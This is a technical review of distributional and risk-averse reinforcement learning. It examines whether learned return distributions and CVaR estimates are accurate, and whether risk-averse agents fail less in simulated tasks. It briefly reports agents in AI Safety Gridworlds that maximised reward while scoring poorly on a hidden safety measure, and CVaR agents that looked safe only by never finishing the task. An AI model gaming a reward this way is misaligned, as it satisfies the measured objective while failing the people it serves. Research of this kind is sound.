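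The audit provides much better evidence about risks that critics wrongly report than about risks they miss. It included states where the learned gap was small, so it could have found trade-offs that the critics had missed, but the games seem to contain few. The control didn't test rare disasters either, because both outcomes of a coin flip are common. A loss with a probability of 0.5% would appear only about ten times in 2,000 rollouts, and a critic with 51 quantiles might not represent it, for the reasons given in the theory of tail errors. The audit also ignores spread that both actions share, so it cannot show whether a critic's overall estimate of danger in a state is right.

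### Whether the learned risk improves a decision

Prasad also tested whether choosing by the learned CVaR led to safer actions. The test covered top-ranked states where the rollouts showed a clear difference in true CVaR at level 0.1. It compared how often each rule picked the action with the higher true CVaR:

| Critic and game | States | CVaR-greedy | Mean-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
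| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% |

Following QR-DQN's learned CVaR instead of its mean reduced the average loss in true CVaR, relative to the best choice, from 1.36 to 0.20 in Breakout but raised it from 0.30 to 0.65 in Seaquest. IQN's CVaR was right more often than the mean in Breakout (79% against 42%) but less often in Asterix (47% against 73%). Prasad found no way to tell from the critic alone whether following its CVaR would help.

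An action that is better at every quantile also has a higher CVaR, so these results do not contradict the absence of confirmed trade-offs. The test may mostly show whether the learned lower tail helps to identify the better action, which is useful even without a trade-off. The samples are small (the 34% in Seaquest is 12 of 35 states). Each test changed only one action before the agent returned to its usual policy, so the results do not show how often an agent would fail if it chose actions by CVaR throughout an episode.

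### Other comparisons with measured returns

Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, found large errors in another kind of task. They trained agents to control four simulated robots, froze each policy and compared the critics' distributions with measured returns. An accurate 80% interval would contain 80% of the returns. Across all the critics and robots, the intervals contained between 0% and 51%. The results for IQN were:

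| Robot | Learned spread divided by true spread | Returns inside the 80% interval | Same, after aligning the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 | 5% | 97% |
| Walker2d | 4.9 | 46% | 100% |
| Hopper | 11.2 | 24% | 100% |
| Ant | 1.2 | 27% | 85% |

The learned distributions had the wrong means, an error that Haußmann and Kandemir attribute to the common technique of training two critics and using the lower estimate. The distributions were also too wide, so their intervals contained too many returns even after the means were aligned. A CVaR-greedy agent using the Hopper critic would greatly overestimate risk. On Ant, however, some of the other critics' distributions were too narrow by about a quarter, so shrinking every distribution would not fix the problem.

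The same paper directly tests whether critics miss risk. In a small task, a risky action leads to a catastrophe with probability 0.5%. Critics that stored 128 equally weighted sample returns got this probability wrong by a factor of more than 100, in effect missing the catastrophe. Even with 2,048 samples, one of the strongest of these critics was still off by about 30%. The paper's own critic, which learns a smooth density, came within about 20% of the true value. But its density estimate needs the size of the catastrophe to vary smoothly, and fails when losses take only a few fixed values.

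*Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Groom, Darvariu and colleagues, 2026) reports results closer to Prasad's control. In a small task where the right choice depended on the 90th percentile of the return, IQN and C51 picked the best action in every state after learning from sampled returns instead of bootstrapped targets. This fits another of Prasad's checks, in which the network could reproduce the true distributions when trained on them directly. Both results suggest that how the agent obtains its targets matters more than how it stores the distribution.

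In a harder test, Groom and colleagues froze a policy for a simulated robot and trained several critics to predict its returns from 1,578 combinations of state and action. C51 had the smallest typical error, at 12.2, compared with 16.7 for IQN and 54.2 for Value Flows, a newer method that gradually transforms random noise into returns. This result is compatible with C51's poor action recommendations in the MinAtar games, because Groom's test measured the distance between whole distributions, while Prasad's depended on small differences between two actions.

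A good score doesn't show that an agent's learned distributions are accurate. On the group of tasks that included the robot test, agents trained with Value Flows succeeded 57% of the time and agents trained with IQN 59%, although the Value Flows critic's error was more than three times as large. Checking the mean is not enough either. In an experiment in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026), one training loss could make the learned distribution collapse while its mean stayed close to the means of accurate critics.

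### Separating chance from ignorance

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the variance of one network's quantiles mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They proposed training two networks, A and B, from different random starting points and comparing their quantiles y:

Epistemic variance ≈ ½ × average of (y_A − y_B)²

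Aleatoric variance ≈ covariance of y_A and y_B across the quantile levels

Suppose networks A and B each output two quantiles. If both output 9 and 11, the covariance is 1 and the squared difference is 0, so the method attributes all the spread to chance. If A outputs 9 and 11 but B outputs 10 and 10, the covariance is 0 and the estimated epistemic variance is 0.5. An agent using only network A would have wrongly counted the spread between 9 and 11 as risk.

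Clements and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where the shorter path ran along a cliff and a gust of wind could knock the agent off. The short path had a mean return of 4.8, while the safe path always returned 4. Agents that penalised either the plain quantile variance or the covariance learned to take the safe path. Those that penalised the covariance learned to do so sooner and fell less often during training. Clements and colleagues counted falls but did not check the estimated variances against measured returns.

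In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained ten IQN critics to drive a simulated truck across a junction with hidden traffic. The truck stopped before the junction, if it still could, whenever the return variance or the disagreement between critics exceeded a set limit. Without limits, it collided in 0.9% of test episodes and took 32 seconds to cross. A limit on return variance reduced collisions to 0.3% but raised the crossing time to 47 seconds. Adding a limit on disagreement eliminated collisions in the tests and raised the crossing time to 49 seconds.

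These results show that the limits reduced collisions, but not that the variance estimates were accurate. A truck that stopped more often for any reason would probably collide less, so a fair comparison would need a truck that stopped equally often at random. A separate test supports using disagreement as a warning. Hoel and colleagues exposed the truck to cars travelling at up to 25 metres per second, after training it with cars travelling at no more than 15. A strict limit kept collisions close to zero, although the truck ran out of time more often. The critics in this test were scalar, so detecting unfamiliar situations did not require return distributions.

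Members of an ensemble can also share errors. *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* (Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta, 2022) trains several quantile critics towards one common target, so their outputs should converge in familiar states and differ in unfamiliar ones. The two networks of Clements and colleagues also learn from common targets. If those targets contain false spread, every network can learn it, and the method will classify the spread they agree on as real randomness. A power-grid controller in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses a penalty that pushes its critics' mean estimates apart. This keeps the critics from becoming identical, but it also makes their disagreement depend partly on the penalty strength the designer chooses.

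Prasad tested an ensemble of five QR-DQN critics that shared their training data. Averaging their quantiles reduced the share of top claims that the audit refuted from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The audit confirmed eight claims in Breakout and none in the other games. Training the agent to be CVaR-greedy did not help, as the audit refuted 88% to 98% of the top claims.

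Another attempted repair rescaled the learned gaps to match the measured ones on some states, then tested the result on others. It worked almost perfectly in the corridor. In the games, it reduced false claims only by shrinking the largest gaps to between 12% and 22% of their original size, and the critic then no longer indicated any real trade-off. Prasad concluded that the critics had no usable information about the true risk. That may be right, but the games had so few trade-offs that such information would have been hard to detect.

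Evidential networks estimate both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with a single network. The network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible distributions, which should narrow as data accumulate. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with ensembles, dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network) and a method based on Gaussian processes. Epistemic uncertainty was required to fall with training and rise in unfamiliar environments. In the theoretical comparison, only evidential networks met both requirements, since ensembles and dropout guarantee neither. The experiments measured learning speed, detection of unfamiliar environments and rewards under changed conditions, but an agent could do well on all three and still misestimate the lower tail of its returns.

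### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction corrects a model's intervals using its past errors, without assuming that the model is right. Gan, Lu and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, 2025) applied it to return distributions. They set aside part of the data, measured how far returns were from the critic's predicted means, and found the distance that covered 90% of these errors. The interval for a new state is its predicted mean plus or minus that distance. The method gives more weight to stored data that resemble the new situation, to correct for differences between the two.

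It is impossible to observe a complete return in a task with no fixed end, so the method adds up a few observed rewards and draws the rest of the return from the learned distribution. This brings back some of the critic's error. At the discount factor of 0.8 used in the experiments, the learned part still has a third of its original weight after five observed rewards. The coverage guarantee therefore includes an allowance for errors in the learned distribution, and this allowance shrinks as the number of observed rewards grows.

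In two small simulated tasks, the critic's original 90% intervals contained fewer than 90% of returns, while the corrected intervals contained close to 90%. The correction also worked when the policy being evaluated differed from the one that produced the data. These results are the most direct evidence that a designer can correct a critic's overall coverage.

An interval can have correct coverage without showing which action is dangerous. Suppose half the stored returns come from a state where the policy takes action A and half from a state where it takes B, and the critic predicts the mean returns correctly, 10 for A and 10.4 for B. The error is always 0 for A, while for B it is 1.6 for the usual outcome and 30.4 for a loss of 20. Since 97.5% of all errors are at most 1.6, the 90% interval is 8.4 to 11.6 for A and 8.8 to 12 for B. Together they cover more than 90% of returns, but they exclude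 B's loss, so B looks as safe as A. Raising the level to 98% would widen both intervals to about 30 either side of the mean, and A would look as dangerous as B. Gan and colleagues note that their method also works with other measures of error, including ones based on quantiles, which would let the width vary between states. The designer would still need enough recorded losses to set the lower limit.

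## Simulator experiments: do risk-averse agents have fewer catastrophes?

A critic with wrong risk estimates can still make an agent safer if its errors happen to favour safer actions, so testing safety requires running the agents and counting their failures. In simulators, agents that choose actions by a risk measure often fail less, usually with a lower average return, but some crashed more often or stopped doing the task altogether. Most experiments change the critic, the risk measure and the training method together, so few can show which change made the difference.

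### Changing only the critic

The simplest test of a distributional critic is to compare it with a scalar one when both agents maximise the mean return. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, in which agents steered a simulated boat to a goal past obstacles and through vortices. The boat could detect obstacles by sonar but could not sense the currents. In the easiest setting, the scalar agent, DQN, collided in 12.7% of test episodes, and the distributional agent, IQN, in 7.3%. In the hardest setting, DQN reached the goal in 66.7% of episodes and IQN in 73.3%.

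Each figure comes from 150 episodes, so the first comparison is 19 collisions against 11, a gap of about one and a half standard errors. The reported spread is across three sets of test maps, with no repeated training runs, so a lucky training run could also explain the difference.

Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) made a similar comparison in *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, training agents to control the attitude of a research aircraft in a validated model. Some agents used soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous actions, and others used a version of it with a distributional critic. The distributional critic made learning more consistent, but the two groups tracked commands about equally well. More consistent learning helps safety somewhat, because a designer who trains only one controller is less likely to get a bad one. Seres and colleagues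 attribute the gain in flight safety to the risk-averse agents, which gave up reward to avoid uncertain conditions.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is an early direct test of safety, using eight small grid tasks. One of its two main agents was Rainbow, which in its standard form combines C51 with five other changes to DQN and chooses the action with the highest mean return. In four of the tasks, a hidden score measures something the reward omits, such as damage to the surroundings. Rainbow and the scalar agent A2C generally maximised the reward but did poorly on the hidden score. A return distribution could not have helped, because it describes only the rewards the agent receives. In another task, the agents learned a route past a lake of lava and then failed when the lava moved. These results show that a distributional agent like Rainbow can be unsafe when it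 chooses actions by mean return. Leike and colleagues did not test Rainbow without C51, so it is unclear whether C51 made the agent more or less safe.

### Changing only the risk rule

The risk experiments in the IQN paper varied the distortion while keeping the critic's design fixed, but they measured game scores, not deaths. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the IQN agent as using its risk rule both to act and to pick the next action in each training target. The critic therefore learns the returns of the cautious policy that the agent will follow.

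Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used the same arrangement with QR-DQN. A spacecraft starts at one of five satellites and chooses which of the others to inspect before its time runs out. A normal inspection earns the satellite's value, between 1 and 4. A high-risk inspection earns 2.5 more with probability 0.85 and loses 8 otherwise. The agent scores each choice by its mean return minus λ times its variance. Abdin trained three agents for each λ and tested them all on the same 4,000 missions:

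| Policy | Mean return | 10% quantile of returns | Missions with a negative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.01 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| λ = 0 | 8.96 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

The most cautious agent had about 40% fewer losing missions than the mean-greedy agent, and the worst return in 12,000 test missions improved from −22.6 to −14.8. But the cautious agent's average return was a quarter lower, below even that of random choice. Part of the remaining risk comes from the rules of the task, which require the spacecraft to continue while it can still reach another satellite, so risk aversion can only change which satellite it inspects next.

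This is good evidence that the risk rule reduces failures when the critic's design stays the same. It is weaker evidence for learning a distribution, because the agent observes each satellite's failure probability. Abdin could calculate the mean and variance of every possible route exactly, without a critic. The best of those routes with about the same variance as the λ = 0.3 agent had a higher average return (7.07) but also more losing missions (11.6%). However, the variance calculated for the routes also includes differences between missions with more and less valuable satellites, while the agent penalises only the uncertainty still ahead of it.

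The boat experiment had a very different result. Its agents trained for the mean return, and the researchers applied CVaR only at test time. Zhang and colleagues propose PAIQN, the second network in the table. It weights the quantiles randomly when choosing actions in training, and these weights become almost equal as training continues.

| Network and test rule | Goal reached, easiest setting | Goal reached, hardest setting |
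|---|---|---|
| IQN, mean | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| IQN, CVaR at 0.75 | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| IQN, CVaR at 0.5 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| IQN, CVaR at 0.25 | 30.7% | 17.3% |
| PAIQN, mean | 96.0% | 82.7% |
| PAIQN, CVaR at 0.25 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| PAIQN, robust rule | 97.3% | 86.7% |

These failures were mostly collisions or exits from the permitted area, which the paper counts together, rather than cases where the boat waited safely until time ran out. With IQN at level 0.25, only 1.3% of the easiest episodes ran out of time, so about 68% ended in a collision or outside the area. That rate was 7.3% when the same network used the mean-greedy rule, and 88% for PAIQN at level 0.25.

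Zhang and colleagues blame CVaR for discarding the upper three quarters of each distribution. Another likely cause is that the critic learned to predict returns for an agent that chooses later actions by their means, so its distributions were no longer accurate once the agent chose by CVaR. The cautious boat also took 83 seconds on successful trips instead of 35, which gave the currents more time to push it into something.

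The robust rule in the last row is much milder. It scores an action by the lowest average return possible when the quantile weights can shift a small, fixed distance from equal. At the setting used for the boat, the score is roughly the mean minus a tenth of the standard deviation. For action B from the earlier examples, this is like raising the chance of loss from 5% to 7.3%, which lowers the score to 9.7, so the agent prefers action A's safe 10. The boat reached its goal in six more of the 150 hardest episodes with this rule than when choosing by the mean, a difference that could be due to chance.

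In the paper's second task, flying a small drone indoors, IQN trained with a CVaR level chosen at random for each episode. The best fixed level at test time was 0.5, at which IQN collided in 6.2% of episodes and succeeded in 70.2%. DQN collided in 23.7% and succeeded in 40.2%. The two agents differ in both critic and risk rule, so this comparison can't separate the effects of each. Still, the contrast with the boat results fits the idea that an agent needs to train with the caution it will use.

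### Blindness to success

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) built a task called the Guarded Maze to show another way that training with a risk measure can fail. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes a random number of points, 32 on average. A longer route avoids the guard.

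The guard lowers the return by 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average, less than the long route's extra steps do, so the short route has the higher mean. But its worst 5% of episodes are much worse. Payments follow an exponential distribution, so these are the episodes with payments above about 44, and their average payment is about 76. An agent that collects about 10 points when no guard appears therefore has a CVaR at 0.05 of roughly −66.

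The standard way to optimise CVaR directly needs no critic. A policy-gradient method plays a batch of N episodes, keeps the worst fraction α, and adjusts the policy in the direction:

(1/αN) × Σ (R − q) × ∇ log π

The sum covers the worst episodes, R is an episode's return, q is the α-quantile of the batch's returns, and ∇ log π is the change in the policy that would make that episode's actions more likely. Greenberg and colleagues used batches of 400 episodes and α = 0.05, so each update depended on 20 episodes.

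Early in training, the worst episodes were those in which the agent met the guard, so it learned to avoid the short route. After about ten updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in the worst 20 episodes of most batches, and all of these returned −32. The quantile q was then also −32, so every term in the sum was zero and learning stopped. At one point the agent reached the goal by the long route in half the episodes of a batch, but such episodes were never among the worst 5%, so the method discarded every example of the behaviour it needed to learn.

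Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. They proved that more training is unlikely to cure it. If a fraction β of episodes share the same lowest return, and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most:

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With β = 0.25 and the batch size above, the chance of escaping in a million updates is below one in ten million. The problem occurs only when many episodes have the same low return, which is common when an agent gets a fixed score for running out of time.

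CeSoR addresses this with two changes. It starts training at level 1, where CVaR is the mean, and lowers the level to 0.05 over the first 80% of training, so that successful episodes count early on. It also learns which conditions lead to low returns and simulates them more often, using weights to correct for the change. In this experiment, it made the guard appear more often and impose larger penalties. Neither change worked alone. With only the gradual schedule, the agent learned the short route before its training became cautious. When dangerous episodes were added without the schedule, training still ignored successful episodes.

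CeSoR also did better in two tasks with rarer hazards. In a driving simulation, the car ahead makes an emergency stop in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR avoided the rare collisions of the mean-maximising agent and lowered the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28%. The ordinary CVaR method did worse on this measure than the mean-maximising agent. In a task about allocating computer servers, sudden peaks in demand occurred about once in 72 episodes. The ordinary CVaR method kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more during a peak. This cut the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 17% compared with the ordinary CVaR method and by 44% compared with the mean-maximising agent. CeSoR's average cost over all episodes was only 7% higher than the mean-maximising agent's.

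The sampler needs a simulator in which the designer can adjust the hazards, so CeSoR helps only with dangers the designer already knows about.

### Optimising CVaR with and without a distributional critic

Greenberg and colleagues also ran QR-DQN in the Guarded Maze. This is one of the few experiments that give a similar risk objective to agents with and without a distributional critic:

| Agent | Critic | Mean return | CVaR at 0.05 |
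|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient for the mean | None | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN for the mean | Distributional | 3 | −73 |
| Policy gradient for CVaR | None | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR only when tested | Distributional | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and testing | Distributional | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | None | 2 | −7 |

The distributional critic did not help with either objective. The two agents trained for CVaR had better worst cases than the mean-maximising agents, but only because they never reached the goal. Judged by CVaR alone, they would seem safer, although they are useless. CeSoR found the long route, and its average return was only 2 points lower than that of the policy gradient for the mean.

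QR-DQN's failure is harder to explain, because its critic learns from all its episodes, including successful ones. Greenberg and colleagues point out that low quantiles give little weight to high returns, and that the critic estimates returns under the current policy. If that policy would later stop short of the goal, the critic's estimate for a first step along the long route is no better than for standing still. Even with a perfect critic, choosing the action with the highest CVaR at each step can fail to maximize the CVaR of the whole episode's return, for reasons given in the theory of risk preferences.

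Luo and colleagues tested that last explanation more directly by including two distributional agents, one that was CVaR-greedy and one that used the tracked target Lim and Malik proposed. They made part of each environment risky by adding random noise to the reward there. In a lunar landing task, for example, landing on the right half of the ground added noise with a standard deviation of 100, which lowers the average reward for the worst tenth of landings there by about 175. Over ten training runs per method, neither distributional agent learned a reasonable policy in the landing task, and neither generally worked well in three robot tasks.

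The ordinary CVaR policy gradient learned to balance a pendulum away from the noise, but failed in a small maze and on two simulated walking robots, which stayed near their starting points. Luo and colleagues' method did well in all these tasks. It mixes a mean-maximising policy with a second, adjustable policy, and learns how much to use each one in each state. A driving agent, for example, needs extra caution only near a hazard and can use ordinary driving skill everywhere else. The mean-maximising policy also raises the returns of some episodes, which prevents the identical low returns that cause blindness to success.

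These results count against the idea that a distributional critic is enough to learn cautious behaviour, but the agents differ in more than their critics. A policy gradient updates after whole episodes, while the distributional agents update after every step and train on stored experience. Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to the distributional agents' objective, which differs from the CVaR of the episode. A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give two agents the same stock, the same expected-shortfall objective and the same network, and have one learn the average shortfall and the other the full distribution.

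### Limits on cost

Many safety tasks give the agent a cost signal separate from the reward, for example one point for every moment spent in a hazardous area. Usually, the agent must keep its average cost per episode below a limit. With a limit of 25, a policy that costs 0 in 99% of episodes and 2,000 in the rest would pass, because its average cost is 20.

Worst-case soft actor-critic, or WCSAC (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), limits the CVaR of the cost instead. High costs are the dangerous ones, so CVaR at level 0.1 is the average cost of the tenth of episodes with the highest costs. For the policy just described, it is 200, far over the limit. The critic learns the mean and variance of future cost and treats the distribution as a bell curve, so the estimated CVaR at level 0.1 is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. If this exceeds the limit, the agent gives cost more weight relative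 to reward.

The bell curve is convenient but can give badly wrong estimates. The policy's cost has a standard deviation of 199, so the estimate at level 0.1 is 369, nearly twice the true value of 200. At level 0.01 the estimate is 550, while the true value is 2,000. A follow-up, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (2022), compares the bell curve with a quantile critic under the same CVaR constraint. It reports that the bell curve may underestimate the cost, and that the quantile critic makes agents more conservative and controls risk well in the more complex tasks. This comparison changes only the critic, but both critics are distributional. The original comparison with agents that limit the average cost changes both the critic and the constraint.

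In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) keep the quantile critic for ordinary costs and add a separate risk term to its training loss. They collect the costs of safety violations from stored experience, fit a smooth curve to them, and compute CVaR from the curve. In simulation, a car-like robot had to reach a random goal while avoiding both solid obstacles and zones it could drive through. It reached its goal more often and collided less than risk-neutral versions. Because the risk estimate comes from the separate curve, the result is stronger evidence for penalising violations than for estimating risk from the critic.

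Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, avoid learning a distributional critic at all. After each batch of episodes, their method compares the observed costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable. If the costs are close enough to the reference, the next update tries to increase reward. Otherwise it only tries to reduce cost. They compared the method with CPO, which limits average cost, and EVO, which fits an extreme-value curve to the highest costs. The results cover six training runs per method, with a cost limit of 25:

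| Task | Method | Episodes within the limit | Average return in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | CPO | 25.8% | 19.21 |
| | EVO | 98.8% | 3.68 |
| | SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.77 |
| Car, reach goals | CPO | 25.7% | 22.86 |
| | EVO | 99.7% | 3.23 |
| | SteinGate | 99.8% | 12.65 |
| Point robot, circle | CPO | 77.5% | 47.16 |
| | SteinGate | 99.2% | 46.15 |

Violations fell substantially, while return fell by about half in the goal tasks and almost not at all in the circle task. CPO's average cost was often close to or above its limit, so part of the improvement may come from enforcing a limit properly and not from attention to the tail. The comparison also leaves out WCSAC, so it cannot show whether SteinGate is better than a distributional cost critic.

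SteinGate controls how often episodes exceed the cost limit, but not by how much. It counts every cost above 25 as 25, so it treats the policy that costs 2,000 in 1% of episodes the same as one that costs 26 in 1% of episodes. Each check in the goal tasks also used only 16 episodes. If 1% of episodes had a violation, 85% of such batches would contain none. The proof that the method bounds risk does not cover the experiments, because it requires a weight of at least 1 on the whole mismatch between observed and reference costs, and the experiments gave a weight of 0.1 to the part for costs below the limit.

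### Learning caution from records

An agent that learns from a fixed set of records has to judge actions that the records rarely or never contain. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) introduces O-RAAC, which learns to imitate the recorded actions and then makes small changes to them to raise the CVaR estimated by a distributional critic. On simulated walking robots with random penalties for risky motion, such as running too fast, O-RAAC achieved higher CVaR than methods that maximise the mean.

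CODAC, from *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021), lowers the predicted return quantiles of actions that are not well covered by its training data. In two navigation tasks, it learned to avoid a risky area even though all its data came from agents that ignored risk. This is encouraging for safety because a company's existing data may come from a system that wasn't designed to be cautious.

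Both methods combine caution about chance with caution about unfamiliar actions, so comparing them with an ordinary offline agent cannot separate the effects of the two. CODAC also deliberately lowers its quantile estimates for unfamiliar actions, so a harmless action can have the same low quantiles as a dangerous one. An operator should therefore not read the quantiles as probabilities.

### How many test episodes a tail measure needs

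A CVaR at level 0.01 from 1,000 test episodes is the average of the ten lowest returns. In the Guarded Maze, where the payments have a known distribution, the standard error of the short route's CVaR at 0.05 is about 20 points with 100 test episodes, 6 with 1,000 and 2 with 10,000. With 1,000 episodes per agent, the gap between −63 and −73 for the two mean-maximising agents would be slightly larger than its standard error, but the gap between −32 and −7 would be clear. Abdin's 4,000 missions are enough to separate loss rates of 12.9% and 7.5%, because each trained agent's rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

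Small tests also tend to make agents look safer than they are. Action B has a true CVaR at 0.05 of −20. In a test of 20 episodes, the measured CVaR is the worst return. There is a 36% chance that no loss occurs, in which case the measured CVaR is 12. The average measured CVaR over many such tests is about −8.5.

Testing an agent on more episodes does not correct for luck in its training. Greenberg and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals in their training curves by resampling episodes, so the intervals show how precisely they measured one agent's performance, but not whether another training run would produce an agent that takes the same route. Repeating the training is especially important when a method can get stuck, as CVaR training did in the maze.

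### When test conditions differ from training

CVaR offers some protection against changed conditions, because it equals the lowest mean return possible when each outcome can become up to 1/α times as likely as in training. In the earlier example, the chance of loss in action B rises from 5% to 20%. This makes the loss four times as likely and lowers B's mean to 5.6, which equals its original CVaR at α = 0.25. An agent that maximises CVaR at that level therefore already accounts for this change. CVaR gives no such protection against a hazard that had zero probability in training, because multiplying that probability by 1/α leaves it at zero.

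In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) trained three kinds of simulated walking robot, then added random noise to their actions only during testing to mimic imperfect motors. All agents used the same kind of distributional critic, so only the risk rule differed. Each setting had five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. On the two-legged robot BipedalWalker, every risk-averse agent had higher returns than the mean-maximising agent at every noise level. On Walker2d, the mean-maximising agent was the most sensitive to noise, and the best agent used CVaR at 0.5. On HalfCheetah, the best level was 0.9, which ignores only the top tenth of returns.

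The best level thus varied between robots, and a designer would have to find it by testing under the changed conditions. The risk-averse agents also did better on BipedalWalker without added noise, so part of their advantage on that task may come from better training rather than robustness. Singh and colleagues measured returns, which include a large penalty for falling, but did not count falls.

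## Experiments on agents that favour the upper tail

Suppose action C returns 100 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. Its mean return is 5, half of action A's certain return, but the average of its best 10% of outcomes is 50. An agent that ranks actions by that average is risk-seeking and picks C. Some designers build in this preference to make an agent explore or to find one outstanding solution. Other agents acquire it by accident, because they treat randomness as uncertainty that learning could reduce, or because they favour actions whose values they have overestimated by chance.

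### Exploration bonuses from upper quantiles

An agent that always takes the action with the best estimate may never discover a better one. A common remedy is optimism: the agent adds a bonus to actions whose value it is unsure about. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, took this bonus from the upper half of QR-DQN's quantiles. Their agent picks the action with the highest value of:

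Q(s,a) + c_t × σ₊, with σ₊² = (1/2N) Σ (θ_i − median)² and c_t = c √(log t / t)

The sum covers the quantiles θ_i from the median upwards, N is the number of quantiles, and t counts training steps. With 200 quantiles, ten of the quantiles for action C equal 100 and the rest equal 0, so σ₊ is 15.8. Actions A and B get no bonus, because A has no spread and all of B's spread lies below its median. The Atari experiments used c = 50. With that value, an agent with perfect estimates would keep preferring C to A for about 317,000 steps, until c_t fell below 0.32.

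The bonus needs to decay over time. In a test with ten options that gave random payoffs, the best option had a standard deviation of 1 and the others had 5. An agent with a constant bonus, based on the whole standard deviation, kept choosing the noisy options because trying them more often did not reduce their spread. An agent with a decaying bonus did much better. A constant multiplier also badly reduced the score on the Atari game Venture.

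Across 49 Atari games, with three runs each, the method's cumulative reward was on average 483% higher than QR-DQN's. A few games where QR-DQN earns almost nothing can dominate such an average, but the method also did better in 12 of 14 games known to be hard to explore. However, the schedule is crude because it depends on the total number of steps, so the bonus shrinks as fast for an action the agent has never tried as for one it has tried thousands of times.

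Mavrin and colleagues also trained an agent in a driving simulator, with a penalty of 1 for any collision or lane violation. It reached near-optimal reward about twice as fast as QR-DQN. They then tested the trained critic with two rules for choosing actions, the mean and the 10% quantile, over 1,000 episodes each:

| Measure | Mean | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 98.7 km | 104.7 km |
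| Distance per wrong-lane violation | 1.35 km | 4.55 km |
| Distance per collision with a car | 1.53 km | 0.70 km |
| Distance per collision with a pedestrian | 16.4 km | 52.3 km |
| Distance per collision with a fixed object | 3.54 km | No collisions |
| Average impact when hitting a car | 1,079 | 497 |

A designer can thus use optimism to collect data and a cautious rule afterwards. Whether the cautious rule was safer here depends on how one measures safety. Mavrin and colleagues stress that it improved almost every measure, but the distances imply about 152 collisions in total, compared with 98 for the rule that uses the mean. Most of the extra collisions were milder crashes with cars.

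### Mistaking chance for ignorance

The constant bonus fails for a general reason, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer state as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The lemma concerns Thompson sampling, an exploration method in which the agent draws one plausible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest value. As the agent learns, its beliefs narrow and it settles on the best action.

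In their construction, one action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and the other always pays 1 − ε, where ε is less than one half. The agent already knows all this. Its beliefs about the two means are therefore exact, and correct Thompson sampling always takes the certain payment. Now suppose the agent draws from its return distributions instead. Half the time the draw for the coin toss is 1, which beats 1 − ε, so the agent takes the coin toss in half of all steps. Over T steps it loses at least:

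½ (½ − ε) T

With ε = 0.1, that is 0.2 per step, or 200 after 1,000 steps. More data cannot help, because the return distribution is already correct.

According to the lemma, such decisions can be "arbitrarily bad". If the worse outcome of the coin toss in the example were −1,000 instead of 0, the agent would still choose the toss half the time, because only the order of the draws matters. It would then lose about 250 per step on average.

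Osband and colleagues add that the opposite confusion can be just as damaging, because an agent that is certain of action B's mean return still risks a loss when it takes that action. Uncertainty about the mean is the right guide to exploration, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous an action is.

A decaying bonus eventually removes the error, but until then the agent collects a disproportionate share of its data from noisy actions. In *Pitfall of Optimism*, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue that using one fixed optimistic criterion causes a lasting bias, and they propose drawing the risk criterion at random instead. Action C then looks attractive under some draws and worthless under others, so the agent tries it without always favouring it. PAIQN, a boat-steering network, randomised its quantile weights in a similar way.

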